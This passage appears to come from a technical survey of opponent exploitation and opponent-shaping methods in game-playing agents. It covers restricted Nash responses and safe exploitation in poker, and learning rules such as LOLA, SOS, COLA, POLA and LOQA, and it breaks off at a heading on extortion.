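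No policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response. Let ε now be the response's exploitability and v the value of the game. A free opponent minimizes the agent's payoff, so the agent gets v − ε whenever the opponent is free. Any policy with an exploitability of ε or less would get at least that much against the same free opponent. If such a policy also earned more against the model, it would be a better reply in the changed game, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already a best response there.

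In matching pennies, an opponent might follow the model, showing heads 60% of the time, with probability p and otherwise play freely. If it always shows tails when free, its overall rate of heads falls to 0.6p, the lowest it can reach. When p is above 5/6, that rate is still above one half, so the matcher always plays heads. When p is below 5/6, the opponent can bring the rate to exactly one half, and the matcher tosses a fair coin. When p is exactly 5/6, the matcher can play heads at any rate from 50% to 100%. The response jumps from one extreme to the other because each unit of gain always adds 5 units of risk. To get a response in between, the matcher has to limit its exploitability directly. With a limit of 0.1, it shows heads 55% of the time and gains 0.02 a round if the model is right.

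In larger games with many decisions, some opponent weaknesses offer more gain for the same risk than others. Suppose a public coin toss before each round selects one of two copies of matching pennies, and the opponent shows heads 60% of the time in one copy and 90% in the other. Exploiting the 90% habit gains 0.8 at a risk of 1, so it is worthwhile once p exceeds 5/9. With p at 0.7, the restricted response always plays heads in that copy and tosses a fair coin in the other. It gains an average of 0.4 a round, out of a possible 0.5, and has an exploitability of 0.5 instead of 1. Mixing the full best response with the fair coin would gain only 0.25 for the same exploitability.

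### Results in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. The full game has about 10¹⁸ states, so they computed strategies in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and has 6.45 billion states. To model a poker program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random, and counted its actions in each situation.

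Johanson and colleagues measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. In the simplified game, the full best responses are at the far end of exploitability scales that run to 8,000 millibets for one opponent and 9,000 for another, so a perfect adversary could win around ten times as much from them as from a player who always folds. For the restricted responses, they chose p separately for each opponent to keep exploitability near 100.

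The next table shows each reply's winnings in the full game, first against the program it was designed for and then averaged over eight programs, including CFR5, which is close to equilibrium.

| Program modelled | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | CFR5 against it | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
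| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

With the right model, every restricted response earned well above what CFR5 earned against the same program. Averaged over all the programs, the restricted responses did about as well as CFR5, which averaged 56, so being wrong about the opponent lost them little. The full best responses did much worse when they met the wrong opponent. Even A60, a weak program, beat every best response except the one designed for it.

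Even a small change in the opponent reduced how much a best response won. The same algorithm produced S1239 and S1399, but it ran longer for one of them. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the best response designed for S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, only slightly less than the 111 won by the restricted response designed for S1239.

Johanson and colleagues then had an adaptive program choose among four replies during 1,000-hand matches. They tested it against two independently written programs that none of the replies was designed for. The adaptive program won more than near-equilibrium play did when it chose among restricted responses, but it did poorly when it chose among full best responses.

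*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* criticises the restricted response as too cautious for an agent that is fairly confident of its model, because it prepares for a free opponent that plays perfectly against the agent. The paper favours guarding against opponents whose play differs only slightly from the model. This would preserve more of the gain but protect less against an opponent that has deliberately misled the agent.

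### Trusting the model only where there is data

Using a single value of p assumes that the model is equally reliable in every situation. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed that this can work badly with little data. Their opponent, Orange, was an overly aggressive poker program that a perfect adversary using the same simplified game could beat by 28 millibets a hand. When they had observed fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the restricted responses more exploitable and less profitable against Orange. Even with a million games, high values of p did well against the model but worse against Orange itself.

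Much of the trouble came from situations in which the records never showed Orange acting, where the model predicted by default that Orange would call. Records of Orange playing against itself were useless because many situations never came up. Records of Orange playing an opponent that never folded worked better because they covered more of the game.

In a data-biased response, the probability that the opponent must follow the model varies by situation. In one version, it rises linearly from zero with no observations to a chosen maximum at ten, so the agent prepares for the worst case where it has no data. This version produced useful replies from any number of observed games, and from records of self-play. With only 100 or 1,000 games it gained very little, but it also took on little extra risk as long as the maximum was below 1. Removing the assumption about calling was not enough by itself.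 A version that reached the maximum after a single observation still did badly when that maximum was high, because one or two observations are weak evidence of how often an opponent calls or raises.

Another version sets the probability at n/(n + s), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant that determines how much evidence the agent needs before it takes a risk. Johanson and Bowling show that this amounts to letting an adversary add s imaginary observations in each situation, and then choosing the reply with the best worst case. Suppose a matcher has seen six heads in ten rounds. With s = 1, the adversary does the most damage by adding one tails. Heads then make up 6/11, or about 55%, so the matcher always plays heads. With s = 12, the adversary can bring the rate down to one half, and the matcher tosses a fair coin. If heads kept coming up at the same rate, the matcher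 would need more than 60 rounds of observations before it always played heads.

### Risking what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can lose up to its exploitability in every round. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) aims for a stronger guarantee in repeated zero-sum games: the agent's expected total never falls below the value of the game times the number of rounds. To achieve this, the agent risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. These mistakes, called gifts, are actions that earn the opponent less than the value of the game even against the agent's equilibrium policy.

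For example, a version of matching pennies could let the opponent pass, which gives the matcher 0.5 whatever the matcher shows. The game's value is still 0, since a sensible opponent never passes. The matcher starts with a fair coin and a tally of zero. If the opponent passes, the tally rises to 0.5, and in the next round the matcher can show heads 75% of the time, which has an exploitability of 0.5. If the opponent then shows tails, the matcher loses 0.5 in expectation, the tally returns to zero and the matcher goes back to the fair coin. If the opponent shows heads, the tally rises to 1 and the matcher can show heads with certainty.

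The tally counts the expected payoff of the matcher's probabilities against the opponent's action, so a lucky toss doesn't increase it. In ordinary matching pennies, a fair coin has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent plays, so the opponent can't make a gift and the matcher can never start exploiting the 60% habit.

Accepting a small fixed loss avoids this problem. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows how to exploit weak play in repeated zero-sum games with essentially no expected risk, by combining minimax play with regret minimisation. A simple betting rule helps show why a small stake can be enough. Suppose the matcher is willing to lose 1 in total, so it starts with a tally of 1 and risks a fifth of the tally each round, up to a maximum of 1. Against an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, the tally typically reaches 5 after about 80 rounds, and the matcher can then play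 heads every time. The matcher's expected loss over the whole match never exceeds 1, however the opponent plays.

### Certifying each policy before playing it

Li and Huang take a different approach to safety, which they call confidence-scheduled restricted responses. Their program measures the exploitability of a complete policy before playing it, and rejects the policy if its exploitability is above a fixed budget. The method has these four steps in Leduc hold'em.

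The program first looks for deviations from equilibrium. It groups the opponent's decisions into 12 pools by betting round, hand strength and whether the opponent is facing a raise, and tracks 30 action frequencies across these pools. Each frequency has a confidence interval that stays valid however often the program checks it. If the opponent's policy is fixed, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%, under some simplifying assumptions about hidden cards and how often each situation occurs. The program confirms a deviation only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.

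It then builds a conservative model from the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 20% of the time in some pool, and the interval for this opponent runs from 35% to 55%. The model raises the opponent's chance of folding by 15 points throughout the pool, although the true difference is probably larger. The model assumes equilibrium play wherever no difference has been confirmed.

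The program then computes a data-biased response to this model, using the same p in every situation. It chooses p from seven values between 0 and 0.9. It chooses again at six points in an 800-hand match, moving up by at most two values each time.

Finally, the program searches the entire game for the opponent's best reply to the proposed policy, which gives the policy's exploitability, a figure Li and Huang call a certificate. If the certificate is within the budget, here 0.15 chips a hand, the program adopts the policy and plays it unchanged. Otherwise it tries a smaller p or keeps its current policy. The check doesn't use the opponent model, so an error in the model can lead the program to adopt an unprofitable policy but not one whose exploitability exceeds the budget. In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, while computing the response takes 6.6 seconds.

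Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents, ten times each. Half of the opponents made one or two blunders and otherwise played an equilibrium policy, while the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The gains below are in chips per hand above the value of the game, measured over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
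|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true policy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Wait for proof of profit, then best-respond to the model | 0.034 | 11 | Not certified |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's full method | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

Simple mixing earned slightly more than the full method but was nearly 14 times as exploitable, although both used the same model of the opponent. A best response is an extreme policy even when the model is close to equilibrium, just as a matcher who expects heads 51% of the time always plays heads. When Li and Huang computed best responses to several opponents' true policies, the reply to the opponent with the mildest deviations was the most exploitable. A mixture plays a policy like this half of the time. The restricted response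 instead changes the agent's behaviour at individual decisions, so it can choose the opportunities that add less exploitability.

Fixing p at 0.5 did almost as well as adjusting it, so most of the benefit came from the restricted response itself. The certificate matters because nobody knows beforehand which p is safe. On a subset of six opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248, well above the budget of 0.15. Raising the budget to 0.30 on the same subset increased the full method's gain from 0.160 to 0.234.

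Li and Huang also tried opponents designed to exploit the program. One computed an exact best response whenever the program changed its policy. In the worst hand, the program's expected loss was 0.063 chips, exactly the maximum its certificate allowed. Without a budget, the same system lost an average of 1.79 chips a hand. Another opponent played badly at first as bait, then switched to a best response. It won 0.009 chips a hand from the certified program and 1.25 from the one without a budget. In 36,000 such hands across three games, no expected loss exceeded the certificate by more than a small allowance for rounding in the solver. The guarantee follows from the mathematics, so these tests mainly show that the software implements it correctly.

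### Slow confirmation and large games

The full method captured only 18% of the available gain against the 24 opponents, largely because small deviations take a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs around 1,000 observations to confirm it, but an 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 per pool. In a separate experiment with the 12 opponents that deviated slightly everywhere, the program confirmed a deviation in one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Two of the seven replies in use after 5,000 hands lost about 0.002 chips a hand, which was within the budget.

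The problem was worse in a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three. After 5,000 hands, the program had gained an average of 0.007 chips a hand, whereas best responses to the true policies would have gained 0.38. Three other opponents in this game each made a blunder that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips a hand. The program gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which each opponent blundered hardly ever arose.

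An agent could look for an opponent's weaknesses by trying unusual actions, but this also exposes it to losses. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the budget to these experiments too. Every policy the agent plays must have a worst-case expected payoff no more than a fixed amount below what a safe starting policy guarantees.

Exact certificates are feasible only in games small enough to search completely. In full-scale poker, an adversary trained to find an agent's weaknesses gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a certificate needs an upper bound. Exact equilibrium policies are also infeasible to compute there, which is a problem for methods that fall back on one. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, adapt safe exploitation to approximate equilibrium policies. *Safe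 and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the usual standard is too strict when the agent's ordinary policy is itself exploitable, and requires only that trying to exploit an opponent does not leave the agent more exploitable than its ordinary policy does.

### Several players and mixed interests

All of these guarantees rely on a fallback equilibrium policy that earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. Games with more than two players, or where players' interests partly align, have no equally good fallback, because equilibrium play loses this guarantee and the policy with the best worst case can be far too cautious.

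*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes that the agent best-respond on the assumption that each opponent does it as much harm as possible with probability ε and otherwise pursues its own interests. If the agent has a model of an opponent, the model can replace the harmful behaviour, which extends the restricted Nash response to games with several players and mixed interests. An opponent that is neither malicious nor foolish may still depart from the agent's equilibrium because it values the outcomes differently than the agent assumes or has computed another equilibrium.

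One of Ganzfried's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. Always swerving has the best worst case. When ε is below 10%, the 90% policy remains a solution for the agent. Above 10%, the agent always swerves, because the other driver now goes straight too often for going straight to be worth the risk. A self-interested opponent then goes straight every time, and the agent gets −1 in every round, compared with an average of −0.1 in the 90% equilibrium.

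A safe equilibrium doesn't limit the worst case either. With ε at 5%, always going straight is also a safe equilibrium strategy for the agent. A self-interested opponent swerves in reply, so the agent gets 1 with probability 95% and −10 with probability 5%, or 0.45 on average. But if the opponent always goes straight, the agent gets −10 every time. The agent must still choose between equilibria, as it must with Nash equilibrium.

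Computing a safe equilibrium is also at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took about 4 seconds on average for random two-player games with 25 actions each, but nearly 8 minutes for three-player games with five actions each, though an approximate method was much faster.

Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, relax the worst-case standard. Their agent weighs its confidence in a prediction against a safety margin, which is how far it will let its guaranteed payoff fall below the best possible guarantee. In the earlier ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a margin of only one point lets the agent play tit-for-tat instead of always defecting, which earns it eight more points if its partner reciprocates. The trade-off is worse in chicken, where each percentage point of probability moved from swerving to going straight gains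 0.01 against a driver who swerves and loses 0.09 against one who doesn't.

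## Anticipating the other agent's next learning step

The replies described so far take the opponent's policy as given or prepare for the worst it could do. An agent facing a learning opponent can also influence what the opponent learns next by how it plays now. PHC-Exploiter gained from this in small repeated games, using a scheme that Chang and Kaelbling designed by hand against hill climbers. A learning-aware agent takes account of the other agents' learning and its own effect on that learning. Opponent shaping means choosing one's play to steer what another agent learns.

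Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into a general learning rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA). A LOLA agent predicts the opponent's next learning step and adjusts its own policy partly to change that step.

### The terms of the rule

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, meaning the adjustable numbers that determine how they play, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected returns. A gradient shows how fast a return changes as each parameter changes. Write ∇₁ for the gradient with respect to θ₁ and ∇₂ for the gradient with respect to θ₂. A naive learner holds θ₂ fixed and moves its own parameters in the direction that raises its return:

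Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

where δ is the step size. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent learns in this way too, with step size η:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

The LOLA agent tries to maximise its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, this is about V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁, the current return plus whatever the opponent's step adds to it. The opponent's step depends on θ₁, because the best direction for the opponent depends on how the agent plays. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ therefore gives an extra term:

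Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁) · (∇₁∇₂V₂)

The extra term is the product of ∇₂V₁, which measures how much the agent gains when the opponent's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂, which measures how much the agent's own parameters alter the direction in which the opponent learns. If either is zero, the agent has no reason or no ability to steer the opponent and learns like a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues left out another term, which measures how the agent's parameters affect its gain from a given opponent step.

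In matching pennies, suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent does so with probability q. The naive gradient is 2(2q − 1), which pushes the matcher towards whichever side the opponent favours. The extra term is −8η(2p − 1), which pulls the matcher back towards a fair coin, because a matcher that leans towards heads gains now but also teaches the opponent to show tails.

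### How the rule produces tit-for-tat

A simplified version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the extra term leads to reciprocity. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability c each round, and the agent cooperates with probability r₁ after the opponent has cooperated and r₀ after it has defected. Under the payoffs used throughout, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the opponent's average payoff changes with c at the rate 2(r₁ − r₀) − 1. A naive opponent therefore learns to cooperate more only if r₁ is more than 50 percentage points higher than r₀.

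If all three probabilities start at one half and η is 0.5, the agent's gradients are as follows:

| | Naive gradient | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (after cooperation) | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| r₀ (after defection) | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

A naive learner lowers both probabilities, because cooperating always reduces its payoff in the current round. The LOLA agent lowers r₀ faster and raises r₁, which widens the gap until the opponent starts learning to cooperate. But if η is below 1/8, the extra term for r₁, which is 4η at the start, is too small to outweigh the naive gradient, and the LOLA agent also begins by lowering both probabilities.

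In the full experiment, each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents. The naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 of constant defection. The LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Both kinds of agent had exact gradients. When they had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA agents averaged −1.17 and naive learners still averaged −1.98. Designers had built tit-for-tat into earlier programs for complex games, but here two selfish learners learned it through training.

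In repeated matching pennies, naive learners kept switching between nearly deterministic policies, while LOLA agents settled on playing heads and tails with equal probability. Foerster and colleagues ran a tournament against several older algorithms, including policy hill climbing and WoLF. LOLA earned the most in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

LOLA also improved results when only one agent used it. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28, compared with −1.99 for a naive learner in the same position. The naive opponent also gained, averaging −1.54 instead of −1.99, though less than the LOLA agent did. The LOLA agent's assumption about its opponent was correct here.

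### When the agent has to estimate the opponent's policy

A LOLA agent needs to know the opponent's payoffs, parameters and step size to compute its update. Foerster and colleagues used the Coin Game to test LOLA without access to the opponent's parameters. In this game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Two agents that take every coin they can reach therefore average 0, and both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone.

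Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, so about 50% were their own. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. When each agent instead had to fit a model to the other's recent actions, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above that of the naive learners. Errors in the fitted model made the gradients noisier and biased them. Even unlimited observation could not have recovered the exact parameters, because many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour.

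These percentages may be unreliable. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found bugs in the original Coin Game program, including one that decided every tie in favour of the red agent, and they consider the published results irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA agents soon learned to defect all the time, even with access to each other's parameters. Their experiments also used a different network, shorter games and a newer way of estimating gradients, so the bugs may not explain all of the difference in results.

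### Two agents that each expect the other to give way

When two LOLA agents play each other, both have the wrong opponent model, since each takes the other for a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma this did no visible harm. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which it does. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each wants to push forwards, but the tandem moves smoothly only if the forces cancel out. The riders try to minimise these losses:

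L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The slope of the first rider's loss with respect to x is 2(x + y) − 2, and the slope of the second rider's loss with respect to y is the same. Two naive learners therefore stop when x + y = 1. Their losses then add up to 0, and if they push equally, each has a loss of 0.

Now suppose both riders use LOLA with step size α. The first rider expects the second to change y by −2α(x + y − 1), and so to ease off if the first pushes harder. Letcher and colleagues keep the term that the original rule drops. With that term, the slope the first rider follows is

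2(x + y) − 2 − 4α[2(x + y) − 1]

Setting it to zero gives

x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α)

which is the formula in the paper's appendix. With α = 0.1, this is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. If the riders push equally, each has a force of 2/3 and a loss of 16/9 − 4/3 = 4/9. In 300 simulated runs, the average loss was also 4/9. The original rule does slightly less damage: without the extra term, x + y settles at 1.25 and each rider loses about 0.31.

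Both riders push too hard because each expects the other to respond by easing off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". A smaller step size reduces each rider's loss, to about 0.02 at α = 0.01, but makes learning correspondingly slower.

Against a real naive learner, the same assumption helps the LOLA rider. With α = 0.1, the total force settles at 1.125, but the LOLA rider keeps increasing its force by 0.025 a step while the naive rider reduces its own by the same amount. Each step lowers the LOLA rider's loss by 0.05 and raises the naive rider's by as much, without limit, because the game doesn't cap the forces. A designer who tested LOLA only against naive learners would see only this favourable result.

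### Predicting the step without trying to influence it

One repair is to predict the opponent's step but treat it as already decided. Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser proposed this rule in 2010, before LOLA, and Letcher and colleagues named it LookAhead. Of the two terms that this prediction adds to the gradient, LookAhead keeps only the one that the original LOLA drops. In the tandem game, the first rider's slope becomes (1 − 2α) × 2(x + y − 1), which is zero exactly when x + y = 1.

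LookAhead also models the timing of updates more realistically. Both agents update simultaneously, so the opponent cannot respond to the agent's new parameters until its next step, whereas LOLA's calculation treats the response as immediate.

Letcher and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, LookAhead converges to any stable fixed point it starts close to. At a fixed point, each player's own gradient is zero. The point is stable if it also meets a condition on the second derivatives that resembles the test for a minimum. The researchers prefer stable fixed points to Nash equilibria as a target because gradient learners shouldn't stop at some equilibria. For example, if both players' losses are xy and one player controls x while the other controls y, then x = y = 0 is an equilibrium because neither player can reduce its loss alone. But if one number keeps rising while the other keeps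 falling, both losses drop without limit.

LookAhead's drawback is that it does not steer the other agent's learning. This makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games, where LookAhead and the original LOLA have the same update, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LookAhead agents mostly defected.

Stable opponent shaping (SOS) combines LookAhead and LOLA. Each update is the LookAhead step plus a fraction p of LOLA's influence term, and SOS recalculates p every time. It uses the full influence term (p = 1) unless one of two conditions requires a smaller p. If the influence term opposes the LookAhead step, p must be small enough that the combined step still points in broadly the same direction as the LookAhead step. If the players' own gradients are small, which suggests that a fixed point is near, p shrinks with the square of their size.

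SOS did as well as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. In the tandem game it reached x + y = 1 with an average loss of 0, even when it started where LOLA had got stuck. But an SOS agent still assumes its opponent is a naive learner, so it limits the harm from that wrong assumption but doesn't correct it.

### Making the two assumptions agree

A more direct fix is to model the opponent as the LOLA agent it is. Second-order LOLA assumes that the opponent uses ordinary LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order opponent, and so on, as in level-k reasoning. Two agents of the same order are always wrong about each other, because each assumes the other is one order lower.

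*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the updates converge as the order of LOLA increases, the limit is consistent under mild conditions, meaning that each agent's update is the correct LOLA response to the update the other actually makes. The updates don't always converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, a large part of the predicted step doubles each time the order increases by one.

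Willi and colleagues therefore compute consistent updates directly. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two agents' updates, which depend on both agents' current parameters. Consistency requires

f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

COLA (consistent LOLA) trains two neural networks to output f₁ and f₂ so that the two sides of each equation nearly match. The trained networks then update the agents' policies. The method needs no derivatives beyond the second, but it does need both agents' losses and parameters.

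Researchers had suspected that LOLA's arrogance came from its inconsistency, and the tandem game can test this. The next table gives each rider's loss when both push equally. It also includes LOLA without the small-step approximation, the version Willi and colleagues use. The figures for consistent riders come from a formula in Willi and colleagues' appendix. At these step sizes, the formula has one solution that the riders can settle on, with a loss of 2α.

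| Step size | LOLA | LOLA without approximation | Consistent riders | Stable fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6.00 | 2.35 | 0.40 | 0 |

Consistency roughly halves the loss at a step size of 0.1 and helps much more at 0.2, but the riders still end up away from the fixed point. Willi and colleagues prove that no pair of consistent linear updates in this game can preserve more than one of its stable fixed points, whatever the step size. At a step size of 1, one consistent pair preserves none of them. The wrong opponent model therefore causes only part of the damage.

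The rest comes from each rider trying to influence the other. At x + y = 1 and a step size of 0.1, a consistent rider correctly predicts that one more unit of force will make the other ease off by about 0.15. This gives each rider a reason to push a little harder, but they both end up worse off when they both do it.

Consistency had clearer benefits in other games, mostly at large step sizes:

- If one player's loss is xy and the other's is −xy, which makes a continuous relative of matching pennies, LOLA and SOS move ever further from the equilibrium once the step size exceeds 1. Consistent linear updates approach it at any step size.
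- In a version of the ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. COLA was the only method that reliably reached the fair split at a large step size. At small ones, every method reached the unfair split.
- In a game of chicken where a crash costs each driver 100, COLA agents learned to swerve at large step sizes, while SOS agents and agents using the usual approximation of LOLA crashed. LOLA without the approximation also swerved, so here the approximation caused the trouble.

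In the prisoner's dilemma with a large step size, COLA's total payoff was close to the best possible, though its version of tit-for-tat was noisier than LOLA's. With a small step size, all the methods led to defection.

Willi and colleagues also correct an earlier claim that competitive gradient descent, a method by Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar, offers a consistent form of LOLA. The successive approximations of competitive gradient descent are higher orders of LookAhead, which has no steering term, and the method defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

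The fixed point isn't the best outcome for the two riders either. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) let each agent minimise its own loss plus a multiple of the other's. If both riders weigh the two losses equally, they settle at x + y = 0.5 and each has a loss of −0.25, which is better than the fixed point's 0. But if only one rider does this and both take plain gradient steps of size 0.1, that rider's loss rises by about 0.13 a step without limit. Qiao and colleagues therefore have each agent estimate how the other's weighting responds to its own, and adjust its own accordingly.

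### A more accurate model that earned less

Foerster and colleagues had already tried second-order LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, to see whether LOLA would start an arms race in which each agent models the other one level more deeply. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, whose learning it models correctly, the second-order agent averaged −1.17 a round and its opponent averaged −1.14. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other, which averaged −1.04 even though each wrongly took the other for a naive learner. Against a naive learner, which the second-order agent models wrongly, it averaged −1.46, compared with −1.28 for ordinary LOLA.

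This is consistent with the definition of model regret, which assumes a best response to a fixed opponent policy. Here the agents take small steps, each based on a forecast of a single opponent step, and the opponent's final policy depends on the whole sequence. A better forecast of the next step therefore need not lead to a better outcome after hundreds of steps.

Foerster and colleagues took the result as a sign that LOLA agents have no reason to switch to higher orders. The evidence is limited, since they tried only one higher order, in one game and with one step size. They also thought an adversary that searches more widely than gradient methods do might be able to exploit LOLA.

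### Models that predict the same behaviour but lead to different updates

LOLA's update depends on the opponent's predicted learning step, which in turn depends on how the model represents the opponent's policy. Suppose one model stores the opponent's probability of heads, q, directly and another stores the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). With the same η, a gradient step on the log-odds changes q only 1/16 as much as a step on q itself when q is 50%, and about 1/120 as much when q is 90%. LOLA's update can therefore differ between two models that both predict the opponent's current actions perfectly, because they predict different rates of learning.

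Zhao and colleagues showed that what LOLA learns in the prisoner's dilemma depends on how the agents represent their policies. LOLA agents that stored their policies as a table of five numbers learned tit-for-tat every time. When the researchers re-expressed the table so that changing one number also shifted the others, LOLA never learned it, although the new table could represent exactly the same policies. With neural networks and the standard payoffs, trained LOLA agents cooperated only 41% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation.

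A further experiment varied only the agent's model of its opponent, fitting it to the opponent's true policy to rule out sampling noise. After mutual cooperation, LOLA agents cooperated again 100% of the time when the model was a plain table and 23% of the time when the table was re-expressed.

Their alternative, proximal LOLA (POLA), drops the assumption that distance between parameters is meaningful. Each agent maximises its return minus a penalty for changing its behaviour, and assumes that the opponent does the same. In POLA's ideal form, two opponent models that predict the same behaviour always lead to the same new behaviour. The practical version only approximates this. After mutual cooperation, its agents still cooperated 100% of the time with either kind of table as the opponent model, and 99% of the time when their own policies were neural networks.

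POLA also learned reciprocal cooperation more often than LOLA in the corrected Coin Game, and did only slightly worse when it had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions. But it needs more computation, because in the longer games a single update took 200 smaller steps, each with newly simulated play. POLA doesn't fix LOLA's inconsistency either, since each agent still assumes that the other ignores its influence.

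### Steering through the opponent's payoffs

POLA and COLA still calculate how the opponent's parameters will change. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it assumes that the agent knows the opponent's learning rule, it depends on noisy higher-order derivatives, and it considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's updates. Some later methods address the third weakness by learning to steer an opponent over many updates.

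*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) models how the opponent chooses actions instead of predicting its next learning step. It assumes that the opponent has an estimate Q(b) of the return from each action b, and chooses b with a probability proportional to exp(Q(b)). The agent can change those returns through its own play. Under this assumption, if cooperating and defecting are worth the same to the opponent, it cooperates half the time. If the agent's retaliation makes defecting worth 1 less, the opponent cooperates 73% of the time, and if it makes defecting worth 3 less, 95%. LOQA's update combines an ordinary reinforcement learning term with one that shifts these probabilities in the agent's favour. It needs no second derivatives and no record of the opponent's learning steps.

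In a Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, two LOQA agents averaged about 0.3 points a step, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA averaged −0.05 and POLA −0.03, so neither lost much by being willing to cooperate. Training LOQA took two hours on one graphics processor, while training POLA took eight.

The difference grew on larger grids, where an agent has to travel further to retaliate and is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. Aghajohari and colleagues set a demanding standard for how well agents had to cooperate with copies of themselves and resist an opponent that always defects. Every LOQA run met it on grids up to 6 × 6, and two of three did on a 7 × 7 grid. No POLA run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3.

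Advantage Alignment, a later method by Duque and colleagues, extends this approach to continuous actions and more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which adds a term to the usual score for each action. The term multiplies how much better than expected the agent has done so far by how much the action benefits the other agents. An agent is therefore more inclined to help the others when it has done better than expected, and to hurt them when it has done worse.

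LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses actions according to its action values, instead of assuming how it learns. Aghajohari and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation, since LOQA can't steer an opponent that chooses differently. For example, retaliation won't change the behaviour of an agent programmed always to defect. The LOQA agent can then only protect itself by defecting too, as it largely did in the Coin Game.

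## Steering a learner over many updates, and being steered

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. An agent that will meet the same learner through hundreds of updates can plan for all of them. In the simplest such plan, the agent keeps one fixed policy and lets the learner find its best reply, so the agent doesn't need to forecast how the learner updates.

### Extortion

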